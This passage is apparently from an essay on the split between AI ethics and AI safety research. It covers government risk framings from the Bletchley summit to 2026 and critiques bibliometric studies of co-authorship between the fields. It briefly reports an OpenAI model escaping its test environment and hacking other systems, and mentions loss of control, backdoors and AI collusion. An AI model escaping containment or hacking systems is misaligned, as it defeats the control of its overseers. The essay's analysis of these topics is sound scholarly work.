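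"Long-term" has the opposite faults. It can make the people it describes sound wise and farsighted, and it suggests that loss of control is remote. Bristow and colleagues thought loss of control might do significant harm within a decade, if it had not already. The pause letter had asked for action within weeks, so it is hard to call its supporters long-termists in the ordinary sense of the word. An OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and by the summer of 2026 Engagious was listing the case under "emerging problems", ahead of future ones.

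Häggström, who wanted to drop "long-term" altogether, had also become less keen on using longtermism to argue for safety. He thought appealing to the interests of people who might live in a million years was a roundabout way to warn readers that AI might kill them and their families. Such appeals might even give the impression that there was plenty of time.

The main disagreement was about whether the danger was real, not when it would arrive. The *Stochastic Parrots* authors called powerful digital minds "imaginary", according to Information Age's *A strange ideology is behind the AI pause*. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, they were disputing the danger's certainty.

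The obvious replacements have problems too. Longtermism is a theory of ethics, so "AI ethics" is an odd name for the side that rejects it. Calling the other side "AI safety" can imply that a person arrested because of a faulty face-recognition match was not in danger. Bristow and colleagues objected to all of these terms but still needed names for the two sides, so they used "Ethics" and "Alignment", capitalized to mark them as stereotypes.

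## 2023–2026: how governments and organizations divide the issues

While researchers argued over which AI risks deserved attention, governments had to decide what to discuss at summits, what officials should test and what to require of companies. In 2016 the White House set aside long-term fears in favour of problems that were already visible, and in 2023 the British government nearly did the reverse.

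### The Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its subject was "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available, plus a few specialised systems that might be as dangerous. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, set two priorities: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government left out misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, but denied that it was minimising these problems and said that existing international and national efforts were the best way to address them.

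Institutions divided the issues among themselves, regardless of when harm was expected. Misuse was already a concern. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises the roundtables, reports that one group judged that GPT-4 and similar systems made attacks slightly easier for unskilled people. Ministers also defined AI safety as preventing harm of any kind, to individuals as well as nations. Discrimination was a safety problem by that definition, but it was outside the scope of this meeting.

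*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that British officials explained the summit's narrow scope by pointing to efforts elsewhere. This explanation had some merit, since the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights and the G7 countries had planned projects on disinformation. But a summit also shows which problems heads of government think are worth their time, and sending discrimination to another forum gave it less of their attention.

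Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had objected to the term "frontier model" that July. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes him calling it a "moving-target term" that excluded existing models from regulation. He was responding to four companies that had defined frontier models as those more advanced than any in existence, which would have excluded everything they were selling. The British government's definition covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so it included the best current models. Strait's objection therefore applies more to the companies' definition than to the government's, though both would have excluded ordinary software for screening tenants.

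The discussions at Bletchley ranged more widely than the priorities. Participants in a roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk to humanity, but that there was not enough evidence to rule it out for future ones. They thought that restrictions on some development, or even a pause, might be suitable in the near term. On the same day, participants in a roundtable on AI's effects on society used "existential" in a different sense, describing the risks of known systems as an "existential threat" to democracy, human rights and equality.

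Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They called fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias critically important, but their agenda for joint work covered only frontier risks. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy as frontier ones. The summit's main practical results were an agreement that governments would help test new models before release and a plan for a scientific report on frontier AI.

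### Harris on the word "existential"

On the first day of the summit, the US vice president spoke at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) acknowledged that people called AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons existential threats because they could endanger humanity. She then asked whether it was not also existential for a pensioner when a faulty algorithm removed him from his health plan, or for a family when biased face recognition sent a young father to prison. She said AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

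A listener could accept all of Harris's examples and still think human extinction the worse danger, since a wrongful imprisonment can ruin a family without making extinction more likely. She defined which issues counted as AI safety but not how officials should choose between them. Both of the threats to humanity she named involve people using AI as a weapon. She did not mention losing control of AI, the central fear in long-term research.

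Harris backed the wider definition by announcing that the United States would have its own AI safety institute and that ten foundations had committed $200 million to causes including workers' rights and preventing discrimination. Little of this approach outlasted the Biden administration. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and that June his officials renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

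The summits' focus also changed. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its meeting a year later the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, Vice President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. People worried about discrimination and people worried about loss of control had competed for space on the Bletchley agenda, and at the later summits both groups also had to compete with people focused on economic growth.

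### From Safety to Security

Britain's AI Safety Institute began with a broader remit than the summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early testing: abilities that criminals or terrorists could exploit, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased outputs, lost privacy and systemic discrimination. The institute soon hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead the work on societal effects, according to its progress report.

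On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

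Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These statements may fairly describe what most of the staff were doing, but they are hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which included bias in one of its four areas. Freedom of speech had not been among those areas. Ministers may have mentioned it to reassure American conservatives, many of whom associated AI safety with censorship, though Kyle did not give that as a reason.

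Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other programmes in his department were addressing bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported work to reduce discrimination. Sunak's ministers had made the same argument at Bletchley. It is less convincing here, because a scheme that supports new remedies is a poor substitute for an institute that can test leading companies' models before release.

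Kyle wanted the institute to study both present and future security risks, including dangers from the models themselves. Its remit covered criminals using cloned voices to defraud pensioners but not biased software rejecting job applicants, although both harms could involve systems already in use.

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was worried about the change. The AI Now Institute, which had become known for studying AI's near-term social effects, objected on the grounds of national security, the government's own concern. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) argued that using frontier models in defence and intelligence work would itself threaten national security, because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

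### Three categories in the International AI Safety Report

The report that governments commissioned at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The 2026 edition sorts risks by how the harm comes about: malicious use (including cyberattacks and biological weapons), malfunctions (including unreliable systems and loss of control), and systemic risks (including effects on jobs and human autonomy). A chatbot that gives bad medical advice and a system that escapes its operators' control therefore both count as malfunctions. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had made a similar connection in 2015 under the heading of "validity".

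The report's categories do not include dates, but its scope still affects which problems readers see. Bengio and his colleagues focused the 2026 edition on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and it no longer has the separate section on bias that was in the 2025 edition.

### Systemic risk in European law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts obligations on AI systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, regardless of how capable they are. It also regulates general-purpose models, with extra duties for companies whose models pose "systemic risk". The legal definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, but the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

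Bengio and his colleagues use "systemic" differently from the Act. Their report applies the term to the broad effects of using AI throughout society and classifies loss of control as a malfunction, whereas the Act treats loss of control as a leading example of a systemic risk.

The Act left the details to a code of practice that companies could sign. The experts' first draft listed six kinds of systemic risk, and their second added a lower tier of additional risks to consider. The third, in March 2025, moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. Four compulsory risks remained: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

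The drafters seem to have reasoned that human rights violations do not mainly come from high-impact capabilities. This reasoning has some merit, since only a very capable model can help an expert design a pathogen, while a small, crude model can be as biased as a large one. But bias in a leading model can spread to thousands of products built on it, and that reach is part of what makes the model's risks systemic. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination when it discusses the risks of these models.

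The same critique said the draft departed from an international consensus, because the 2025 International AI Safety Report had classified privacy as a systemic risk. The report and the Act define "systemic risk" differently, which weakens this comparison but does not affect the argument from the preamble.

In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), civil society groups said that if a risk is optional, the maker of a model can argue that it need not tell its customers about that risk. For example, a small company might build hiring software on somebody else's model, which has learned to mark down applicants with career gaps. The Act makes the small company responsible for its product, but the problem comes from training that the company did not do and cannot inspect.

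The final code, published in July 2025, moved partway towards the critics' position. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess the four specified risks and must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, a company looks for these other risks by compiling a list from broad types of risk in an appendix before major decisions such as releasing a model. It therefore has to consider discrimination, but can stop there if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. Cyberattacks are among the four specified risks, so they always require a full assessment.

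Of these schemes, the code is closest in logic to the 2015 document, because both sort problems by how capable the AI is. The drafters did not need to borrow this idea, though, because the legal definition they had to apply already contained it.

### Where the lines fell, and why

This table compares how the 2015 document and the later schemes treat four issues.

| Issue | 2015 document | Bletchley priorities | UK institute, 2023 | UK institute, 2025 | Final EU code |
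|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | No separate item | Left to others | Included | Dropped | Assessed if the company identifies a systemic risk |
| Job losses | Short-term | Left to others | Not a testing priority | Not mentioned | Not a specified risk |
| Cyberattacks by people | Mainly short-term | Included | Included | Included | Always assessed |
| Loss of control | Long-term | Included | Included | Included | Always assessed |

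Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had mostly put cyberattacks and loss of control on different lists, but governments grouped them together and tended to separate both from discrimination and jobs. This division between security and social policy is closer to the division between AI safety and AI ethics than to one between the far future and the present.

National security accounts for much of this pattern. Ministers argued in the British institute's founding paper that only governments could run some tests, because those tests required very sensitive knowledge. A university can check whether a model gives worse advice to women, but it can't easily check whether the model's instructions for a nerve agent would work. That is a sound reason for a public laboratory to specialise in weapons, but it doesn't justify neglecting discrimination, which a different public body could test for.

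Changes of government mattered more in the United States than in Britain. A Conservative government gave the British institute its work on bias and a Labour government ended that work, so party ideology doesn't explain the British change well. Ministers may have wanted to stay close to the Trump administration. The change came days after the Paris summit, which is consistent with that motive. Kyle's stated reasons were security, public expectations and economic growth.

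Companies stood to benefit from short lists of duties, and critics suspected that they had influenced both the frontier concept and the European code. There is little evidence that they influenced particular decisions. The press release announcing the British institute's narrower remit also announced an agreement with Anthropic, which shows a close relationship but not that the company asked anyone to remove bias from the remit.

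None of these bodies used "short-term" or "long-term" as a test of what to include. The British institute promised research to support both "short and long-term AI governance". The long-term community is more likely to have had an effect through its people and money. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) describes a technology fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show what Heinrich would have done without the fellow. Years of advocacy probably help explain why loss of control was on the Bletchley agenda.

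### Organisations that take on both

Russell now leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before the summit there, and its second in the same city a year later. In 2015 he and his co-authors had listed law and ethics under the short term. The association's name presents safety and ethics as two requirements for the same technology, without assigning either to the short or long term. The association invites both communities, and its success will depend on whether people who join for one subject also engage with the other.

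Loi and his co-authors wrote in September 2025 that AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns against harmful uses of automated decisions, takes current, medium-term and long-term risks seriously. They agreed with longtermists that future people matter, but refused to make artificial general intelligence the sole focus.

They also accused many forecasters of technological determinism, of assuming that superintelligence will happen and then asking how to live with it, when a society could ask whether it wants such a system and who should build it. The charge fits company leaders who describe their product as inevitable, but not the people who called for a pause in 2023, who must have thought development could be stopped.

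Loi and colleagues thought work on accountability and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They argued that this fails when longtermists rank problems by expected future lives, because the ranking leaves out principles that are not quantities, such as human dignity. They wrote that one framework "is designed to override the other" and that genuine dialogue is impossible as long as that framework dominates.

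The argument works against someone who ranks every problem by that calculation, but it does not apply to safety researchers who, like Häggström, prefer to argue from the danger to people alive today. As Stix and Maas had argued, people who disagree about ultimate priorities can still agree on a particular law.

Loi and his colleagues argued that human rights violations might weaken democracy, that weak democracies might fail to cooperate, and that countries that cannot cooperate might be unable to deal with a threat to humanity's survival. They called this path as plausible as one through misaligned AI, and thought longtermists neglected it because it is harder to model. They admitted that researchers would need to test whether that bias exists.

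A longtermist could reply that long chains are improbable. If each of the three steps has, to use an invented figure, a 30% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 2.7% chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But people who take a 1% chance of extinction seriously can hardly ignore 2.7%. On these figures, longtermists would have reason to support work on discrimination on longtermist grounds, provided that it made the first step less likely at a reasonable cost.

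### The coalitions of 2026

The political argument over AI has involved more than two camps. In 2023 the security expert Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, identified people worried about the far future, people alarmed by present harms, and a third group moved by profit or national security. By 2026 American disagreements over AI did not always follow party lines. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, noted that Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren had taken the same side on an AI bill. (Justen disclosed that his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy.) The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* also described AI as an issue that divides conservatives.

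Safety campaigners were looking for allies beyond people who feared extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make popular material about AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Some videos safety groups backed left out the direst forecasts and dealt with how fast AI was improving, or with existing systems that had behaved unexpectedly. The campaigners' new allies did not necessarily share those forecasts.

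Their opponents had much more money. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump were attacking the safety community as "doomers". In 2023 critics had suspected AI companies of encouraging talk of extinction for their own benefit. Three years later, part of the industry was paying to discredit that talk. This makes it harder to treat warnings about catastrophe as a corporate message, though it does not prove the earlier suspicion wrong, because a company's interests can change.

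The Trump administration responded to voters' complaints. With the November midterm elections approaching, it embraced some regulation in March 2026, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. It made gestures towards child safety and protecting communities from higher electricity prices, in a plan that also encouraged companies to build data centres quickly and prevented states from passing their own AI rules. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on the national security risks of the most powerful AI. Within a few months, the administration had acted on children, household bills and very capable systems, and it gave no sign that it saw these as rival causes.

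The attempt to ban state AI laws at the federal level shows how a broad coalition could form. Such a ban might stop a state from protecting children from chatbots, workers from unfair software and the public from catastrophic accidents. Campaigners on all these issues would have a reason to oppose it, even if they disagreed about which danger was worst. In 2018, Baum looked for a common opponent for presentists and futurists and found only researchers who did not care about AI's effects, a much less definite target than a bill in Congress.

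Opposition to data centres could produce a less stable alliance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that AI companies were worried about public dislike of data centres. It also reported that most people found AI only modestly useful, while many of those building it feared it could destroy humanity. A resident who wants lower electricity bills and a safety researcher who wants slower progress might both oppose a new data centre. The resident may be satisfied if the company pays for its own power station. Moving the project to another state would also satisfy the resident, but would do almost nothing for the researcher.

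## 2025–2026: measuring the distance between AI ethics and AI safety

For years, people such as Baum had relied on their reading and personal experience to judge whether researchers in AI ethics and AI safety worked together. From 2025, several teams tried to find out by counting papers and authors.

### Sorting 6,442 papers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) made the first large count of who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover AI, machine learning or language processing in general. The other three are AIES and FAccT, which both began in 2018, and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

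The researchers selected papers in two stages. First they kept any paper that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". On papers they had labelled by hand, this caught 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but with false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. They therefore gave the titles and abstracts to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether each paper was mainly about AI ethics or AI safety. This reduced 11,831 papers to 6,442. Two people checked a sample of 120 decisions and agreed closely with the model.

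The model decided which papers to keep, but the keywords decided which field each one belonged to:

score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A paper with a score of 1 counted as pure safety, one with a score of 0 as pure ethics, and one with any score in between as mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. Each author also had a score, calculated in the same way from all their papers combined.

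Some of the keywords are poor guides to a paper's field. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper about explaining loan refusals to applicants could count as safety. "Meaningful human control", a phrase the 2015 document used about weapons, is on the ethics list. The language model had to assign a field to each paper it kept, and its labels might have been better than the keywords because its input included the abstract.

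### Homophily among six authors

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller drew a link between any two authors who had written a paper together, and measured homophily as a share of the links:

homophily = links between authors in the same field ÷ all links

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work on safety, and Dev, Ella and Femi work on ethics. Each pair of safety researchers has written a paper together, which makes three links. Ella has written one paper with Dev and another with Femi, which adds two more. Chloe and Dev have also written a paper together, which adds a sixth. Five of the six links are within a field, so homophily is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. Three of the four links that involve a safety author stay within safety (75%), and two of the three that involve an ethics author stay within ethics (67%).

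The real network gave almost the same figures: 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics.

Whether 83% is high depends on what chance would produce. Suppose we keep the six links but assign the three safety and three ethics labels at random. Whatever label one end of a link gets, two of the five remaining labels match it, so on average 40% of links will be within a field. For the real network, the published percentages imply a chance level of about 51%, which clearly supports Roytburg and Miller's report that their result was well above chance.

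But random labels are an easy baseline to beat. Authors are labeled by their papers, so coauthors will tend to share a label for that reason alone. If Ana and Ben wrote their only two papers together, their scores are identical whatever the papers were about. Homophily is easier to interpret when the trait exists before the relationship, as when people of similar ages become friends. A fairer test would label authors by their earlier papers and then see whom they chose to work with.

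### Half of the regular authors were mixed

The network includes only the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection. Of these, 27% were pure safety, 22% were pure ethics and 51% were mixed. The mixed majority is hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's description of their main finding, that more than four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

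This description can't be right, because a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together. Their joint paper would contain at least one keyword, which would count towards both of their scores, so at least one of them would not be pure. If the calculation had included only pure authors, homophily would have been exactly 100%.

The mixed authors must therefore have been counted on one side or the other. The three published percentages are consistent only if there were just two categories. For every 100 links between the fields, 73.5% for safety implies about 277 links within safety, and 68.2% for ethics implies about 214 within ethics. Together these make 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, which matches the third published percentage. Roytburg and Miller probably put each mixed author on the side where most of that person's keywords fell, but the paper does not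 give the rule.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose Chloe and Dev's joint paper uses keywords from both lists, which makes both of them mixed.

| Treatment of the two mixed authors | Same-field links | Links counted | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put each on the side where most of their work lies | 5 | 6 | 83% |
| Make "mixed" a third category and count only links between two pure authors of one field as same-field | 2 | 6 | 33% |
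| Leave out both authors and their links | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The 83.1% is best read as the share of links that join people who lean the same way, though many of these people may also have done some work on the other side.

The 51% is not good evidence of integration either. A single keyword is enough to classify an author as mixed, so someone with ten safety papers and one abstract that mentions "stereotyping" counts the same as someone who divides her time equally between the two fields. It would help to know how many mixed authors were near the middle of the scale. Others can find out from the data and code linked in the version that Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026, in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

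### Paths between the fields

Roytburg and Miller also looked at chains of co-authors. In the small example, Ana can reach Femi in four steps, through Chloe, Dev and Ella. Every path between the two fields goes through both Chloe and Dev, so if either left research, no chain would connect the fields.

In the real network, the 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. This figure overstates how much the two fields depend on a few go-betweens, because well-connected people are on most of the short paths between any two groups in this network. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the same 1% were still on 52.9% of the paths between the two made-up groups, so the division between ethics and safety adds only about five percentage points. A second baseline, which rewired the links at random but kept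 the number of links per author, gave 38.3%. That is further below the real figure, but rewiring breaks up every research group as well as any division between the fields.

Roytburg and Miller tested how fragile the connections were by removing the best-connected authors. They report that connectivity fell much faster than in the baselines, but their own table does not support this. After they removed 200 authors, the share of paths that went through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 in the baseline with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with rewired links. They also point out that no paths went through the top 1% after 100 removals, but the same happened in both baselines, presumably because the top 1% had only about 46 members.

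Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. An appendix in Roytburg and Miller's 2025 version, omitted from the proceedings, puts the figure at 23.6% for two safety authors and 15.0% for two ethics authors. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the cross-field figure differed from the within-field average by one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

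The 21.5% baseline is also higher than it should be. Shuffling makes every pair of authors equally likely to count as cross-field, so the result should be close to the average for all pairs. If 55% of authors are on the safety side, as among the pure authors, the average of the three real figures is about 18.5%. It reaches 21.5% only if about five-sixths of authors are on the safety side. The shuffling may have given safety and ethics labels to mixed authors who had no such label in the real count and who were better connected. If so, part of the gap between 16.9% and 21.5% does not come from the division between fields.

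The homophily result is the most convincing of the three, despite its built-in bias. The other two show much less separation than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" suggests.

### What safety researchers study

People can use each other's ideas without writing a paper together, so co-authorship only partly measures the distance between AI ethics and AI safety. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh looked at what the papers were about.

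Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh first reviewed safety research on its own, in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They worried that people had come to equate AI safety with existential risk, which might put off researchers who cared about safety for other reasons. They searched two databases in November 2023 and followed references from 11 influential papers, including the 2015 research priorities document. This gave them 383 papers, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, as when a system performs badly because some of its training data is mislabelled. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included papers on systems that resist correction and the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

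Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that dividing safety research into near-term and long-term problems may oversimplify it, because ideas such as robustness and corrigibility come up at several time horizons. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had made much the same point about their four technical headings.

The review's search method made this conclusion more likely, though. It looked for AI papers with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it included work by engineers who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. It left out online forums and most unpublished papers, where people who worry about catastrophe do much of their writing. The review is therefore good evidence that a lot of research on making AI reliable has nothing to do with existential risk, but weaker evidence about the community that calls itself AI safety.

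### Four ways to treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's second study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), combined those 383 papers with about 1,400 more from 35 safety laboratories and institutes and from individual researchers. It compared these with everything published at AIES and FAccT. The latest version covers 3,555 papers.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly its authors discuss the other field's positions, and integration is how far they bring the concerns of both fields together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count a score of 3 or 4 as high, which gives four combinations of high and low scores that they call modes of engagement.

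| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | What the authors do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | Reject the other field's view of the problem |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total | Work within one field and say little or nothing about the other |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | Include both fields' concerns without discussing where they conflict |
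| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | Discuss the disagreements and build on both fields |

The quarrels of 2023 hardly appear in this literature. Only 1.5% of ethics papers (about 26) and 0.3% of safety papers (about 6) were confrontational. The difference fits Häggström's impression that ethics researchers attacked safety more often than safety researchers attacked ethics. Safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to fall into the coexistence and bridging modes, but those modes were also rare.

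The 95.4% figure is harder to interpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the model's instructions assigned the lowest engagement score to any paper that did not mention the other field. A researcher who studies mislabelled data and never mentions AI ethics would therefore count as disengaged without having refused to discuss anything. Using the other field's methods did not count as engagement either, so an ethics researcher could adopt a training technique from safety research and still count as disengaged.

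About 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers in this group mentioned the other field, usually in passing.

### Checking the model's scores

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tested the language model by scoring 272 papers themselves: all 172 that it had first put in one of the three rare modes, and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

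kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two judges agree on 74% of papers and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

At first, kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is fairly low. The two authors then read the model's reasons wherever their scores differed from the model's, and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62. Reading the reasons may well have corrected some careless human scores, but it also means the later figures are no longer an independent check. The earlier figures are a better guide to how closely a person's scores would match the model's if the person hadn't seen its reasons.

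Low agreement matters more for the rare modes than for the main result. Moving ten papers in or out would change the number of confrontational papers by almost a third but would barely affect the 95.4% share of disengaged papers. The check on disengaged papers also covered only 100 of them. Even if all 100 were classified correctly, up to about 3% of the rest, or roughly 100 papers, could still be misclassified. The three rare modes would then have about 260 papers instead of 163, and disengagement would still be above 92%.

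### Shared and separate problems

Although so few papers discuss the other field, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study many of the same problems, including opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor records of training data, and malicious use. Their reasons often differ. When a system is hard to interpret, ethics researchers tend to ask how to explain its decision to the person affected, while safety researchers want to monitor and control the system. Both fields also study how to find out what people value and build those values into a system.

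Other subjects appeared almost entirely in one field. Face recognition, working conditions, and ways for people to challenge automated decisions belonged to ethics. Hidden backdoors, training systems to explore without causing accidents, and collusion between AI systems belonged to safety.

The papers that discussed the other field were mostly about values. Moral reasoning was a subject of about 31% of bridging papers and the same share of confrontational ones, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers dealt with making systems robust against attack, a subject of 20% of disengaged papers. In 2015, Russell and his co-authors had connected their two lists through engineering and put law and ethics only under the short term. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found nearly the opposite connections. Their method partly explains this, because a paper on ethics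 has more room to discuss another field's positions than a paper on an algorithm does.

Joint engineering work could be useful because fixing a problem in one field can cause a problem in the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can make the models more biased against marginalized groups. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that would require a model both to resist jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass its safeguards) and to treat different groups fairly. Developers could then see whether improving one result had worsened the other.

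The wording of titles and abstracts in the two fields has become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. This could mean that the fields are converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that it could also mean more researchers are using AI to help them write.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, with Serena Oduro, 2026) found a much sharper contrast, using a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% and passed the share on ethics. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this difference comes from the definitions. Silva defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, so a paper about a harm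 to people was likely to be classified as ethics. The definitions are less able to explain why only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and none made it a central subject, since a highly capable system could treat people differently by race as easily as a simple one.

### How much silence is normal

Researchers in most fields seldom mention most other fields. Neither Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh nor Roytburg and Miller compared ethics and safety with another pair of fields, so their results don't show whether the gap is larger than ordinary specialization would produce. For example, if 99% of papers on computer vision and machine translation were disengaged under Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scoring rules, ethics and safety would seem unusually engaged with each other, but if the figure were 80%, they would seem unusually disengaged.

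Other studies suggest that the normal amount of separation between research areas varies a lot. *We are Who We Cite* (2023) found that some branches of language-processing research cite their own literature much more than other branches of similar size. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared 106,622 papers from five areas of AI and found clear differences in how their authors collaborate. It did not include ethics or safety, but its methods could supply a baseline.

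Safety research is also divided internally. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of 200 prominent safety papers from 2015 to 2025, found that university and company researchers formed distinct clusters, linked by a small group of people who had worked in more than one place. Roytburg and Miller found a similar pattern between ethics and safety. The social scientists who did the 200-paper study can't yet say whether the pattern is specific to AI safety, so they want to add a comparison field.

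However, computer vision and machine translation would be too lenient a comparison. Ethics and safety researchers both say they are trying to protect people from harm by AI, so they have more reason to read each other's work. Computer security and privacy would be a better comparison, since they also overlap in subject but each have their own specialists.

### A test of the 2015 headings

None of these studies measured time horizons. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include both "existential risk" and "jailbreaking", a problem with chatbots now in use. Their ethics keywords include "job automation", whose effects could last for generations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that the divide between the fields is "often a proxy" for the one between present harms and long-term risks, but they did not score papers by when the harm would occur.

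The two studies also can't show whether the gap widened after January 2015, because Roytburg and Miller's papers begin in 2020 and the ethics papers in the other study begin in 2018. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, did find a marked increase in safety research from 2015. The research priorities document appeared that year, but Musk's money also arrived then, and deep learning was taking off.

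A better study would start with papers from about 2010. Readers who did not know each paper's authors, date or venue would rate how capable the AI it discussed was and, separately, when the effects would be felt. For each year, the researchers would then count how often people working on short-term and long-term problems wrote together or cited each other, and compare this with the rate expected by chance and the rate between two other fields, such as security and privacy. They would label people only by their earlier work. If the gap was as wide in 2012 as in 2018, the 2015 document did not create it.

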